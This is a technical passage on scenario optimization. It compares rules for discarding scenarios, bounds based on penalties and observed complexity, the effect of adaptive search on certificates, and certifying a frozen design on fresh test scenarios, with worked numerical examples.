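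In many problems, some stages have fewer than d support constraints. The cascade then fills the batch with the remaining scenarios that come first in the designer's numbering. These extra discards may not improve the objective. The bound holds for any numbering, but the final objective depends on which one is used. Each program must also be non-degenerate, meaning that its support constraints alone reproduce its solution. Repeated scenarios can violate this condition, and they also cause problems for the general theorem.

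Romao and colleagues tested the cascade on a resource-sharing problem in which a manufacturer makes one product at d sites and wants to maximize total output. The stock of each resource is fixed, but the amount each site needs per unit is random, so a plan fails if any resource runs out. With ten sites, 2,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, they computed how many discards each bound allows at each ε and compared the resulting output. The cascade's bound gave about 4% more output at ε = 0.08 and no improvement at ε = 0.03 or below. At ε = 0.03 its bound would permit 18 discards, but the cascade can remove only 10 because the next batch would bring the total to 20. For 100 discards, the cascade solves 11 programs instead of 1,101.

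The 4% arises because more scenarios can be discarded at the same ε. Romao and colleagues caution that the comparison with greedy removal depends on the problem and may turn out differently in other cases.

### When k is not a multiple of d

Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs*, extend the cascade to any k. It removes as many full batches as fit into k. From the next set of support constraints it removes only the number still needed, again starting with the lowest-numbered. For fully supported problems, the binomial sum then bounds the risk if its upper limit is K + d − 1, where K is k rounded up to a multiple of d. (The printed theorem starts the sum at i = 1, but the proof and the paper's own comparisons require i = 0.)

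The rounding is necessary because a partial batch can increase the number of scenarios needed to reproduce the run. With two variables and one discard, two scenarios determine the first solution, and the rule removes one of them. Three scenarios reproduce the run if the other still supports the new solution, but four are needed if the new solution rests on two entirely different scenarios. The proof uses four because it needs a single number that works for every sample.

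In the regression example, every k from 91 to 95 therefore has the same certified ε, about 8.7%. A designer who has begun a batch should finish it, because removing the rest cannot raise the objective value and does not change the certificate.

The bound from Romao and colleagues is not always tighter than the general one, although they state that it is. With 2,000 scenarios, 50 variables, one discarded scenario and β = 10⁻¹⁰, their bound requires rounding k up from 1 to 50 and certifies an ε of 8.7%. The general theorem certifies 5.8%, since its combinatorial factor is only 50. The general theorem applies to the same decision because, if removing a constraint changes the optimum, the new optimum must violate that constraint.

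One of the paper's comparisons also needs correcting. For 200 scenarios, 24 discards, 30 variables and β = 10⁻⁶, the paper reports ε = 0.29, against 0.59 for the general bound. Solving the paper's condition gives about 0.46; the basic bound gives 0.29 with no discards. The extension is still clearly better than the general bound in this case, but by much less than the paper reports.

### A bound on the mean for other rules

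*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee that does not require convexity. The guarantee is derived from the reasoning behind conformal prediction, which uses held-out errors to set the width of prediction intervals. Suppose that the rule discards k scenarios, the decision satisfies all the others, and the procedure ignores the order of the scenarios. Suppose also that at most ζ of the retained scenarios determine the decision, so that removing any other retained scenario and rerunning the whole procedure would leave the decision unchanged. Then the mean of V(x*) over samples is at most (k + ζ)/(N + 1).

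The proof uses the leave-one-out argument from the basic theory. We add a new scenario to the sample and run the procedure on all N + 1 scenarios. If the original decision violates the new scenario, the procedure must either discard that scenario or count it among the ζ scenarios that determine the decision. Otherwise, the decision would be the same with and without the new scenario, and would have to satisfy it. At most k + ζ of the N + 1 scenarios are discarded or determine the decision, and each scenario is equally likely to be the new one.

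For a fully supported problem, the cascade meets the condition with ζ = d. It discards every scenario that supports a decision before the final one, so a retained scenario that does not support the final decision did not support any earlier one. In the regression example, the mean risk is then at most 95/2,001, or 4.75%.

Calafiore warns that the condition "is not automatic for arbitrary removal heuristics". Taking a retained scenario out of the sample can change which others the rule discards, as happens with greedy removal. With the ten points above and one discard, the greedy rule drops 24 and returns the interval from 0 to 22, which contains the point 1. If 1 had not been in the sample, dropping 0 would have shortened the interval by 10, and the rule would have returned the interval from 10 to 24.

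This failure can make the bound false if the designer sets ζ = d. For N uniform points, one discard and two variables, the bound on the mean risk would then be 3/(N + 1). The greedy rule's mean risk is 3.5/(N + 1), because the rule drops whichever end has the larger gap. Counting a third retained point, whose position determined which end to drop, makes ζ = 3 and gives a valid bound of 4/(N + 1).

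Other heuristics fail more badly, such as discarding the k points farthest from the sample mean. Every retained point shifts the mean a little and might change which points are discarded, so in the worst case ζ is N − k and the bound is vacuous.

Even where the condition holds, a bound on the mean risk is much weaker than a certificate. From a mean of 4.75%, Markov's inequality gives only about 52% confidence that the risk is below 9.8%. Calafiore does not claim a bound on the probability of a bad sample at this level of generality. For convex problems solved with the cascade, his result adds nothing because the binomial sum already implies the same bound on the mean. It is more useful for non-convex procedures, if the designer can show that few scenarios determine the outcome.

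### Which rule to commit to

The table compares the three rules on the regression example, with N = 2,000, k = 90, d = 5 and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Rule | Computation | Certified ε | Guarantee on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 541 programs | 9.8% | None |
| Optimal | Up to 3 million candidate decisions | 9.8% | No worse than the true optimum at ε − ν |
| Cascade | 19 programs | 8.4% | None |

When there are few variables, the greedy rule with the general theorem is a reasonable choice. The certified risk is 1.4 percentage points higher, but the designer may change the rule at any time, even after seeing the results.

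The cascade's advantage grows with the number of variables. With 50 variables and 100 discards, again from 2,000 scenarios, it certifies about 11.8%, compared with 19.3% for the general theorem. It solves three programs instead of about 5,100. However, the designer has little control over the result, because the cascade removes scenarios in only two batches of 50.

The cascade's bound applies only to the decision it returns. If the designer sees that one scenario in a removed batch could have been kept, puts it back and discards a more profitable one, the result comes from a different rule, and the certificate returns to 9.8% or worse. Trying several orders for filling the batches and keeping the best result is also a choice made after seeing the data, but the designer can account for this by dividing β by the number of orders tried. The certificate should state the rule, k and any order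 used, all fixed before the designer looked at the sample, and an auditor should rerun the cascade to confirm them.

A designer who commits to the cascade can also run the greedy rule on the same sample and choose between the two decisions afterwards. Each decision keeps its own certificate, and both certificates hold together with confidence 1 − 2β, so at β = 10⁻¹⁰ running both rules barely reduces the confidence. But if the designer chooses the greedy strip because it is narrower, its certified risk is 9.8%.

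## Penalizing violations and certifying from the observed complexity

The designer can also choose not to fix k in advance. In a slack-penalized program, the optimizer may violate any scenario by accepting a penalty, and it decides how many to violate and by how much. The designer then computes the certified ε from a count made after solving the problem.

### Pricing violations

Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, write the constraint as f(x, δ) ≤ 0, where f is convex in x and a positive value measures how badly x fails in situation δ. Each scenario gets a slack variable ξ_i, the amount by which x may break its constraint, and the objective charges a price ρ for the total slack:

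minimize c(x) + ρ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N), subject to f(x, δ_i) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

In the barrier example, raising the barrier slightly adds that amount to the objective and reduces the penalty by ρ times that amount for every scenario above the barrier. The optimizer therefore raises the barrier until at most 1/ρ scenarios remain above it. With 552 scenarios and ρ = 1/93.5, it leaves 93 above, which gives the same barrier as discarding the 93 largest. If ρ is greater than 1, it violates none. If ρ is less than 1/552, the penalty is too small to hold the barrier up, so x falls until another constraint stops it.

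Garatti and Campi prove that the objective value c(x*) never decreases as the penalty weight ρ increases. To see why, let c₁ and S₁ be the objective value and total slack at a weight ρ₁, and c₂ and S₂ those at a higher weight ρ₂. Each solution is optimal for its own weight, so c₁ + ρ₁S₁ ≤ c₂ + ρ₁S₂ and c₂ + ρ₂S₂ ≤ c₁ + ρ₂S₁. Adding the two inequalities gives S₂ ≤ S₁, and the first inequality then gives c₁ ≤ c₂. As ρ grows without limit, the program approaches the original one with every scenario enforced.

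The risk usually falls as ρ rises, but not always, because ρ weights the total size of the violations rather than their number. A larger ρ can lead the optimizer to replace one large violation with several small ones.

This method needs only one convex program for each ρ, although the program has N extra variables. For the same number of violated scenarios, its cost can never be lower than that of optimal removal. It can be higher because each violated scenario still adds a penalty to the objective, which pulls the decision towards satisfying that scenario, whereas a removed scenario no longer affects the decision.

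### Reading ε from the solution

As with discarding, the share of scenarios that x* violates tends to understate its risk. *Scenario optimization with relaxation* (Campi and Garatti, 2020) adds that two designs violating the same share of their samples can have quite different risks. The certificate therefore uses the complexity s, which for the slack program is the number of violated scenarios plus the number of active ones (those with f(x*, δ_i) = 0) needed to reproduce the solution.

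For s below N, solve

C(N,s) · t^(N−s) = (β/N) · Σ C(i,s) · t^(i−s), with i running from s to N − 1,

for t between 0 and 1, where there is exactly one solution. Then V(x*) is at most ε(s) = 1 − t with confidence 1 − β. If s = N, the bound is 1 and certifies nothing.

The equation is easier to interpret after multiplying both sides by Nε^(s+1):

Nε · Pr{exactly s} = β · Pr{more than s},

where both probabilities refer to the number of times an event of chance ε happens in N independent trials. At the solution the probability on the right is usually close to 1, so ε is roughly the value at which Nε · Pr{exactly s} has fallen to β.

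Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, write out the proof of a related bound. When no scenarios are discarded, their proof extends that of the basic bound as follows.

1. Draw s scenarios and solve the problem with them alone. Let F_s describe how often all s are needed to reproduce the decision, and with what risk. Every F_s is unknown.
2. In a sample of m scenarios, the complexity is s and the risk is v when some group of s scenarios determines the decision and the decision satisfies the other m − s. The probability of this is C(m,s)(1 − v)^(m−s) dF_s(v). Added up over all s and v, these probabilities equal one, for every m.
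3. For fully supported problems these equations have only one solution, as before. In other problems many combinations of F_s satisfy them, so the proof looks for the combination that makes a failure at sample size N most likely.
4. That search is a linear program, and any suitable set of weights on its equations gives an upper limit on its maximum. Give weight β/N to each of the equations for m = 0, …, N − 1. The failure probability is then at most the sum of the weights, which is β, provided that C(N,s)(1 − v)^(N−s) is at most (β/N) Σ C(m,s)(1 − v)^(m−s) for every v above ε(s). The polynomial equation gives the smallest ε(s) for which this is true.

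A two-sided version also limits the risk from below. It adds equations for samples larger than N:

C(N,s) · t^(N−s) = (β/2N) · Σ C(i,s) · t^(i−s) + (β/6N) · Σ C(j,s) · t^(j−s),

with i running from s to N − 1 and j from N + 1 to 4N. This equation has two non-negative solutions for s below N. One minus the smaller solution is the upper limit on the risk, and one minus the larger is the lower limit, or zero if that is negative. Both limits hold together with confidence 1 − β. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, show that intervals of this kind are centred around s/N.

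### A regression with a Gaussian kernel

Campi and Garatti test the two-sided bound on 2,000 points scattered around a wavy curve. As in the earlier regression example, the design is a strip meant to contain the next point. Here, the strip's center curve comes from a Gaussian kernel, so the optimizer chooses from an infinite-dimensional family of curves. The objective is the sum of the strip's half-width, a small penalty on the curve, and ρ times the total distance by which points lie outside the strip.

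Campi and Garatti solve the program for 15 values of the penalty weight ρ, from 1 down to (3/5)¹⁴, plot cost against risk, and choose ρ = (3/5)⁹, or about 0.0101. The complexity is then 105, and with β = 10⁻⁴ the risk lies between 3.2% and 8.0%. The 105 points are either outside the strip or exactly on its edge. Widening the strip slightly raises the objective by that amount but lowers the penalty by ρ times as much for each point outside. At the optimum, therefore, at most 1/ρ points, or 99, can be outside, and at least six must be on the edge.

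The general theorem for discarded scenarios cannot certify this design because d is infinite. For a strip with five variables and 100 discards, which also add up to 105, the theorem certifies 9.2% at the same N and β, and the cascade's bound would be 7.3%. The observed complexity gives a bound between these two, and the designer did not have to fix the number of violations in advance.

However, the 8.0% does not account for the choice among 15 penalty weights. For all 15 intervals to hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁴, the designer must divide β by 15, which widens the chosen interval to 3.0%–8.4%.

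Campi and Garatti also repeated the design at the chosen penalty weight on 200 new samples and estimated each design's risk from 10,000 further points. All 200 estimates fell inside their intervals. This is reassuring but only weak evidence that the failure rate is at most β, because 200 trials would most likely produce no failure even if the intervals failed ten times as often as the theorem allows.

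### When the observed bound helps

A bound based on the observed complexity must hold for every value that s might have taken, which makes it looser than if the complexity were known in advance. One benchmark from Wooding and colleagues, without slack and with β = 10⁻⁶, seeks the shortest interval around 100 points. The complexity is always 2, and the designer knows this beforehand. The two-sided equation gives an upper limit of 20.9%, while the basic bound with d = 2 gives 15.4%.

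The other benchmark is to plan a path for a robot past a wall whose position is uncertain. The program has 118 variables, but 38 of them are controls, which determine the other 80 through the equations of motion. With 38 variables and 500 scenarios, the basic bound certifies a limit of 14.4%. After solving the program, Wooding and colleagues find that a single scenario determines the path, which lowers the limit to 4.0%.

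The observed bound is therefore most useful when d is large and the designer has no proof that fewer than d scenarios matter. A designer can also compute both bounds and report the lower one, if each uses β/2.

### What the lower limit assumes

The lower limit requires non-degeneracy, meaning that, with probability one, only one irreducible list of scenarios reproduces the solution. Garatti and Campi's 2019 theorem assumes this for both limits, but the one-sided bound that Wooding and colleagues use does not need it.

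The lower limit on the risk can fail when the problem is degenerate. Suppose a designer chooses capacities for 100 pumps to minimize their total, and each scenario requires one randomly chosen pump to have a capacity of at least 1. In 99.6% of samples of 1,000 scenarios, every pump appears at least once, and the resulting decision never fails. Reproducing that decision takes one scenario per pump, so the complexity is 100. With β = 10⁻⁴, the two-sided equation then gives a lower limit of 6.0% on the risk, although the true risk is zero. The problem is degenerate because most pumps appear in several scenarios, and any one of a pump's scenarios is enough to set its capacity.

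Campi and Garatti exclude such cases by assuming that, for every fixed x, f(x, δ) equals zero with probability zero. Rounded measurements can break both this assumption and the general theorem's. The assumption isn't needed to certify an upper limit on risk, but it matters when arguing that a design uses the risk it was allowed or that its risk is too high.

### The consistency conditions

Step 2 of the proof relies on three properties of the design procedure, which must hold for samples of every size. Garatti and Campi prove their 2019 result for any procedure that has them, so it covers more than the slack program. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) states them for several requirements at once. For one requirement they are:

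- The order of the scenarios does not affect the decision.
- Adding scenarios that the decision satisfies leaves it unchanged.
- Adding scenarios of which the decision violates at least one changes it.

The slack program clearly meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because a new scenario that x* satisfies needs no slack and so cannot make another decision better than x*. Whether it meets the third is less obvious. Suppose a building code limits the barrier to 0.8 and the optimizer has already reached this limit. Another flood above 0.8 then adds to the penalty but does not change x*.

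*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) solves this problem by treating the decision as x* together with a list of the violations. A new violation always changes the list, even if x* doesn't change. The complexity has to include every violated scenario because removing any of them would also change the list.

### Testing the removal rules

We can apply the same conditions to the removal rules with k fixed. The results below follow from the definitions, not from a published theorem.

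Optimal removal passes if its solution is unique and violates exactly k scenarios. It returns the decision with the lowest objective value among those that violate at most k scenarios. If this decision satisfies a new scenario, it still violates only k, and the new scenario can only rule out other decisions, so the rule returns it again. If it violates the new scenario, it violates k + 1 and is no longer allowed, so the rule chooses another.

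However, the complexity may exceed k + d. In the earlier example with ten points, optimal removal discards 0 and 1 and returns the interval from 10 to 24. Given only these four points, the rule would discard 10 and 24 and return the interval from 0 to 1. Two more points, such as 18 and 20, are needed to make the competing intervals longer than 14, so the complexity is 6, although k + d is 4.

In the regression example with five variables, 90 discards and β = 10⁻¹⁰, a complexity of 95 would give a certified ε of 8.9%, compared with 9.8% from the general theorem. The bound based on the observed complexity remains better up to a complexity of 108, so optimal removal could need up to 13 extra scenarios to exclude its competitors and still have the lower ε. Finding the complexity would mean repeating a search that already takes a lot of computation on many sublists. The designer does not need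 to find the smallest list, because any list that reproduces the decision gives a valid ε, although a larger list gives a higher one.

Greedy removal can fail the second condition. Suppose a designer places a depot on a straight road to minimize the greatest weighted distance to any customer, and may discard two customers. The customers are at 0, 5, 18 and 20, all with weight 1. The greedy rule discards the customer at 0, which lowers the greatest distance from 10 to 7.5, and then the one at 5, which lowers it to 1. The depot ends up at 19.

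If we now add an urgent customer at 19 with weight 10, the depot is already there, so the decision satisfies the new scenario and should not change. But the greedy rule begins with all customers, for which the best position is about 17.3 and the greatest weighted distance is also 17.3. Discarding the urgent customer lowers that distance to 10, while discarding the one at 0 lowers it only to 12.7. The rule therefore discards the urgent customer, then the one at 0, and puts the depot at 12.5, whereas optimal removal would have left it at 19.

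The new customer changed the result because an earlier decision in the greedy run violated that customer's constraint. The observed-complexity bound therefore does not cover greedy removal in general, and the designer should use the general theorem instead. The cascade can fail in the same way, but its bound accounts for this.

### Discarding after counting support constraints

Picallo and Dörfler combine discarding with the observed complexity in a way that does not require the removal rule to be consistent. The designer first solves the problem with every scenario enforced. If the solution has few support constraints, its certified risk is below the permitted ε, and the designer uses the difference to discard scenarios.

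Suppose that the rule discards k of N scenarios, that the final decision violates all of them, and that it has s support constraints among the rest. The certified ε then solves

C(N,k) · C(N−k,s) · (1 − ε)^(N−k−s) = β/(N−k+1) · Σ C(m,s) · (1 − ε)^(m−s),

with m running from s to N − k. (The printed equation has a different binomial coefficient inside the sum, but the proof requires this one.) The result assumes non-degeneracy.

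The factor C(N,k) counts every possible set of discarded scenarios. It is much larger than the factor in the general theorem because the proof cancels the term v^k instead of using it to shrink the bound. The bound is therefore weak for large k. In the regression example, with 90 discards and s = 5, the bound certifies 19.7%, about twice the general theorem's 9.8%.

The method does better when a problem has many variables, few support constraints and few discards. Picallo and Dörfler consider a decision with 30 variables that must stay inside a sphere of random radius, uniform between 0 and 1. Only the smallest sampled sphere matters, so s is always 1. At ε = 5%, the exact solution to the chance-constrained problem reaches a radius of 0.05. With 923 scenarios and β = 10⁻³, their bound allows five discards and an average radius of 0.007, compared with 0.001 when every scenario is enforced.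 The general theorem with d = 30 needs about 1,600 scenarios for five discards. (The paper lists 1,535, which is slightly too few.)

A designer who works out beforehand that only one sphere can matter does even better, because Calafiore's version of the general theorem then uses 1 in place of 30. This allows 26 discards from the same 923 scenarios and raises the average radius to 0.029. A designer without this knowledge can observe the number of support constraints instead, but that is a rather weak substitute here.

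Their theorem also treats k as fixed, but their procedure chooses k after seeing s. A certificate should correct for this by dividing β by the number of values k can take. In the sphere example k can take only six values, from 0 to 5, and dividing β by six still allows five discards.

Picallo and Dörfler apply the procedure to a simulated power grid with 123 nodes. Every 15 minutes from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m., the operator sets the output of solar and wind generators so that all voltages stay within 5% of their nominal value with probability 95%. Discarding scenarios lets the generators feed in about 1–2% more energy than enforcing all of them. With perfect knowledge of the voltages, the gain would be roughly 10–15%. Discarding raises the average of the grid's highest voltage from 1.040 to 1.041 times the nominal value. The limit is 1.05, so the procedure recovers only a small part of the unused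 margin.

### What Scen-Opt computes

Scen-Opt, the toolbox that Wooding and colleagues released in October 2026, automates these certificates for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, with or without slack. The user supplies the program, the scenarios, β and one or more values of ρ. The software solves the program and selects the scenarios whose constraints have a nonzero dual value, which measures how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were loosened. It checks that these scenarios alone give the same optimal value, then tries to delete them one at a time. It enters the number of scenarios that remain into the two-sided equation as the complexity.

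If Scen-Opt finds that an active or violated scenario is unnecessary, it reports degeneracy and gives no lower limit. The remaining list of scenarios may then not be the shortest possible, but a longer list only raises the certified ε.

Wooding and colleagues leave the user responsible for several assumptions. The program must have a unique solution for every sample that could have been drawn, and the software can test for degeneracy only in the sample it is given. It also cannot check that the scenarios are independent draws from P. When the user enters several values of ρ together, Scen-Opt multiplies β by the number of values and reports the lower confidence. The user has to account for values tried in separate runs.

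The user must also make sure that the constraint expresses the real requirement. In one benchmark, a buyer orders five kinds of fresh produce on a budget of $12,000 a day, and the order should cover demand after spoilage. With 500 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the complexity is 7 and the certified risk is 6.7%. Yet the order covers lettuce demand on only 0.2% of days and tomato demand on 72.4%.

The two results are compatible because the benchmark uses a different program from the slack program described above. Wooding and colleagues make the slack part of the decision and pass ρ = 0 to the solver. The 11 variables listed match five order quantities plus six shortfall allowances, one for each product and one for warehouse space, shared by all 500 scenarios. The certificate limits the probability that a shortfall exceeds the allowance the optimizer chose for it. With a separate slack variable for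 each scenario, the same order would violate nearly all 500 scenarios, and the certified ε would be close to 100%.

The shared allowances also affect the reported cost. Wooding and colleagues put the expected daily loss from shortages at $66.20, at a charge of $100 per missing case. But the order contains 40.4 cases of lettuce, about 33 cases remain after spoilage, and mean demand is 94 cases. Lettuce alone therefore falls short by about 61 cases on an average day, a loss of about $6,100. The reported figure comes from dividing the total penalty by 500, which would be correct only if each scenario had its own allowances.

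## Searching over many designs and testing the winner

Designers usually compare several values of k, change the cost function, look at the results and try again. The design they finally choose may look good only because its scenarios were misleading, so they also have to account for the alternatives they considered. The table shows how much four kinds of search weaken the certificate in the regression example with 2,000 scenarios, five variables and 90 discards. Every row has an overall confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

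| Search on one sample | Certificates that must hold together | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of removal rules, all with k = 90 | 1 | 9.8% |
| Ten values of k | 10 | 10.0% (at k = 90) |
| 100 five-variable programs, listed in advance | 100 | 10.2% |
| Five-variable programs chosen after 33 bits of feedback | 8.6 billion | 11.6% |

### Alternatives fixed in advance

The general theorem covers all removal rules at the same k, so a designer can try many of them without weakening the certificate. Comparing several values of k weakens it slightly, because Campi and Garatti add the β values of the certificates. To keep the total for ten values of k at 10⁻¹⁰, the designer can set each β to 10⁻¹¹, which raises the certified ε at k = 90 by 0.2 percentage points. A designer who expects to use k = 90 can instead give it half of the total and split the rest among the other nine values, which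 raises ε at k = 90 by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Changing the cost function, a constraint or the model class creates a new program with its own candidate decisions, so it needs its own certificate and its own share of β. The new program may also have a different d. For example, a strip around a curve of degree five has d = 7 instead of d = 5, and at k = 90 its certified ε is about 10.4% even before the designer divides β.

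Programs that the designer solves and then abandons count too. The list can be open-ended, because if the j-th program gets β/(j(j + 1)), the shares never add up to more than β. But the list must not depend on the scenarios. If the designer thinks of degree five only after seeing that the cubic strip misses a bend in the data, the data helped to choose the second program, and adding the β values of the two programs is no longer enough.

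### Redrawing the sample

A designer with a simulator can also throw the whole sample away and draw another. This is dangerous if the designer keeps the sample that gives the best objective value.

In the threshold example with 15 scenarios, no discards and ε = 0.2, a single sample gives a barrier that is too low with probability 3.5%. Suppose the designer, who wants to minimize the height x, draws 20 independent samples, computes a barrier from each, and builds the lowest. A barrier's risk is 1 − x, so the lowest of the 20 is also the riskiest. It fails the requirement if any of the 20 does, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰, or 51%. The mean risk rises from 6.25% to about 21%, and the average height falls from 0.938 to 0.789, below the true optimum of 0.8.

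The sum of β over the 20 samples is 20 × 3.5% = 70%, which would have warned the designer. With β = 10⁻¹⁰ the sum would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a small β allows for a moderate number of redraws if someone counts them. No β protects against a designer who redraws until the barrier is below 0.8 and reports only the last sample. An auditor who sees only that sample cannot detect the others. The certificate should therefore state how many samples the designer drew, and a designer who uses a simulator can commit to a random seed beforehand.

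The designer would have done much better to pool the 20 samples. With all 300 scenarios in one sample, discarding the 47 largest keeps the probability of failure at 3.3% and gives an average height of 0.841. If the samples were kept separate, each would need 29 scenarios, or 580 in total, to bring the lowest design's probability of failure down to a similar 3.0%, and its average height would be 0.884.

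*Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) describes a method that runs several trials and selects one by its number of violated scenarios rather than its cost. Each trial draws N scenarios, solves the program with a small random subset of them, and counts how many of the N the resulting decision violates. The method keeps the trial whose count is closest to a target.

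For fully supported problems, if the chosen decision violates k of its N scenarios, the probability that its risk exceeds ε is exactly the cascade's bound, without the combinatorial factor, regardless of the number of trials. The trials are independent and the choice depends only on the violation counts, so once we know a trial's count, learning that it was chosen gives us no more information about its risk. This argument fails if we choose by cost instead. As Cannon notes, any criterion that may be correlated with the violation probability is subject to the worst-case bound.

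Cannon's example is the smallest sphere in four dimensions that contains a normally distributed point with probability of about 80%. Each trial solves the program with only 15 scenarios and counts violations among 100,000. A trial has at least a 3.5% chance of landing in the desired range, so 84 trials are enough to find a sphere with a risk between 19% and 21% with probability 90%. Together the trials use 8.4 million scenarios, and they don't guarantee that the chosen sphere is the smallest one with that risk.

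Cannon states the bound for other convex problems too, with d replaced by the largest possible number of support constraints. The bound can fail if the number of support constraints varies from sample to sample. Suppose that 70% of years are dry, so that even a barrier of height zero holds, and that in the remaining years the highest water level is uniform on [0,1]. A designer bases the barrier on one scenario and draws 99 more, and the barrier fails in 20 of the 100. The bound gives a probability of about 3% that the barrier's risk exceeds 29%. But the design scenario is a dry year 70% of the time, and the barrier then has height zero and a risk of 30%. Given 20 failures, the probability of this case is 38% by Bayes' rule. A designer who searches for a trial with 20 failures will often find a barrier of height zero that failed unusually few times by chance. With 100,000 scenarios per trial,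 chance has little effect on the fraction of failures, so the sphere example is safe in practice. With a few hundred, the designer should count violations only among scenarios that the design did not use, and add β over all the trials.

### Feedback from the same scenarios

A designer who learns from each result may end up with a program that nobody could have listed beforehand, but the number of programs the designer might have reached can still be bounded. If the designer has used the scenarios to answer b yes-or-no questions (b bits of feedback), there are at most 2^b different sets of answers. Each set leads to one program, and each program's certificate fails with probability at most β, so the chosen program's certificate fails with probability at most 2^b β.

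Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) for any analysis that has a guarantee for each fixed set of earlier answers. They assume nothing about how the analyst uses the answers, so the analyst may be a person, an algorithm or both. The proof uses the same kind of union bound as the proof for discarded scenarios.

Each bit the designer learns from the data doubles β, so a β of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 10⁻⁴ after 20 bits and 0.86 after 33. Two objective values with five digits each can form 10¹⁰ different pairs, so if a designer reads both and then changes the program, β rises to 1 and the certificate no longer guarantees anything. A plot of all 2,000 points contains thousands of bits.

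More data can pay for the feedback, because the required sample size grows only linearly in b. For one-variable designs with no discards and ε = 10%, the certificate requires 2^b × 0.9^N ≤ β, or

N ≥ (ln(1/β) + b ln 2) / 0.105.

With β = 10⁻¹⁰, this is 219 scenarios without feedback, and each bit of feedback adds fewer than seven. Using 100 bits requires 877 scenarios, and using 1,000 bits requires 6,798. With the sample fixed at 2,000, as in the regression example, 33 bits raise the certified ε by 1.8 percentage points. In practice, the bits are hard to count, because anyone who looks at the data informally receives an unknown number of them.

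The bound allows for the worst way the designer could use the answers. Most questions do not lead to a design that exploits accidents of the sample, but a search for low cost can do so unintentionally, as the 20 barriers show. Dwork and colleagues point to a classic simulation by Freedman, in which an analyst selects the variables that look significant and then runs a regression on the same data. Relationships appear significant in the regression even when none exist.

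Counting bits ignores how much each answer reveals about any one scenario. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, limits that with differential privacy. An algorithm is η-differentially private if replacing one scenario changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^η. Dwork and colleagues' version of the result applies directly to scenario certificates. Suppose a certificate fails with probability β for each fixed program. If η for all the answers together is at most √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), the certificate fails with probability at most 3√β for the program chosen after the answers. With 2,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻¹⁰, η can be up to about 0.075, and the failure probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, however many bits the answers contain.

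But the answers must be noisy. The standard method of adding random noise would give one violation rate computed from 2,000 scenarios a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Ten rates would have to share the same η, so each would have a typical error of about 6.7 points, which is more than the 4.5% of scenarios that the regression strip violates. Privacy is more useful with a much larger sample.

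Later work looked for a single measure of how much the answers reveal about the dataset. Dwork and colleagues define max-information as the largest factor, on a logarithmic scale, by which any answer can raise the probability of any dataset. Max-information of b bits multiplies the probability of a bad event by at most 2^b, and it covers searches that combine short answers with private ones. Russo and Zou used mutual information, which averages over the possible answers, to bound the expected error. This average is too weak for a certificate with a tiny β, because by a formula from Dwork and colleagues, one bit of mutual information can raise an event's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5%.

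### Testing a frozen design

The designer can avoid this accounting by freezing the design and testing it on new scenarios. It then doesn't matter how the search was done or how long it took, because it did not use the test scenarios. The frozen design has a fixed risk V(x), and the number of failures among n new scenarios is binomial with parameters n and V(x).

If the design fails in j of the n scenarios, the certified ε is the largest value of e for which

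Σ C(n,i) eⁱ (1 − e)^(n−i) ≥ β, with i running from 0 to j.

If the true risk were above this value, the probability of seeing so few failures would be less than β. The value can be computed by bisection. For a strip that misses 90 of 2,000 fresh points, the bound is 8.1%, the same as the earlier result for a strip fixed before the draw. The bound is 9.8% when the optimizer chooses which 90 points to miss.

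Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) note in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that the bound is at most ln(1/β)/n when there are no failures. Certifying a risk of 0.1% with β = 10⁻¹⁰ therefore takes about 23,000 fresh scenarios with no failures. The new scenarios must be independent draws from P, but the test does not require convexity, a count of variables or a removal rule.

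If new scenarios are easy to generate, there is little reason not to run a fresh test. If the designer has only a fixed record, holding scenarios back for testing leaves fewer for the optimizer. Suppose the designer in the regression example fits the strip to 1,000 points, discarding 45 of them, and tests it on the other 1,000. The test gives a bound below the 9.8% available without splitting only if the strip misses at most 43 of the new points. That would take some luck, because the strip missed 45 of the points it was fitted to. The optimizer also had half as much data. With five variables, it is better to use all 2,000 points for the design.

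With 50 variables, the fresh test gives the better certificate. Without splitting the data, the general theorem certifies a failure probability of at most 18.3%. If the design built on 1,000 scenarios failed in 95 of 1,000 new ones, more than twice its failure rate in the design sample, the fresh test would still certify at most about 16.5%. The fresh test also remains valid when the designer has lost track of the search and can't get a certificate from the design data.

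Dietrich and colleagues compared the two approaches on reachable sets. A reachable set contains the states a system can be in at a given time, and the design problem is to enclose simulated end states in a small region. The systems were the Duffing oscillator, which can behave chaotically, and a quadrotor model with six state variables. The researchers had 3,000 simulated scenarios for each and set β = 10⁻⁹. The last row of the table shows the results of using all 3,000 scenarios for the design and certifying it from its observed complexity, with a version of the theory for non-convex problems.

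| Design scenarios | Test scenarios | Certified ε, oscillator | Certified ε, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 3,000 | 0 (observed complexity) | 3.5% | 5.1% |

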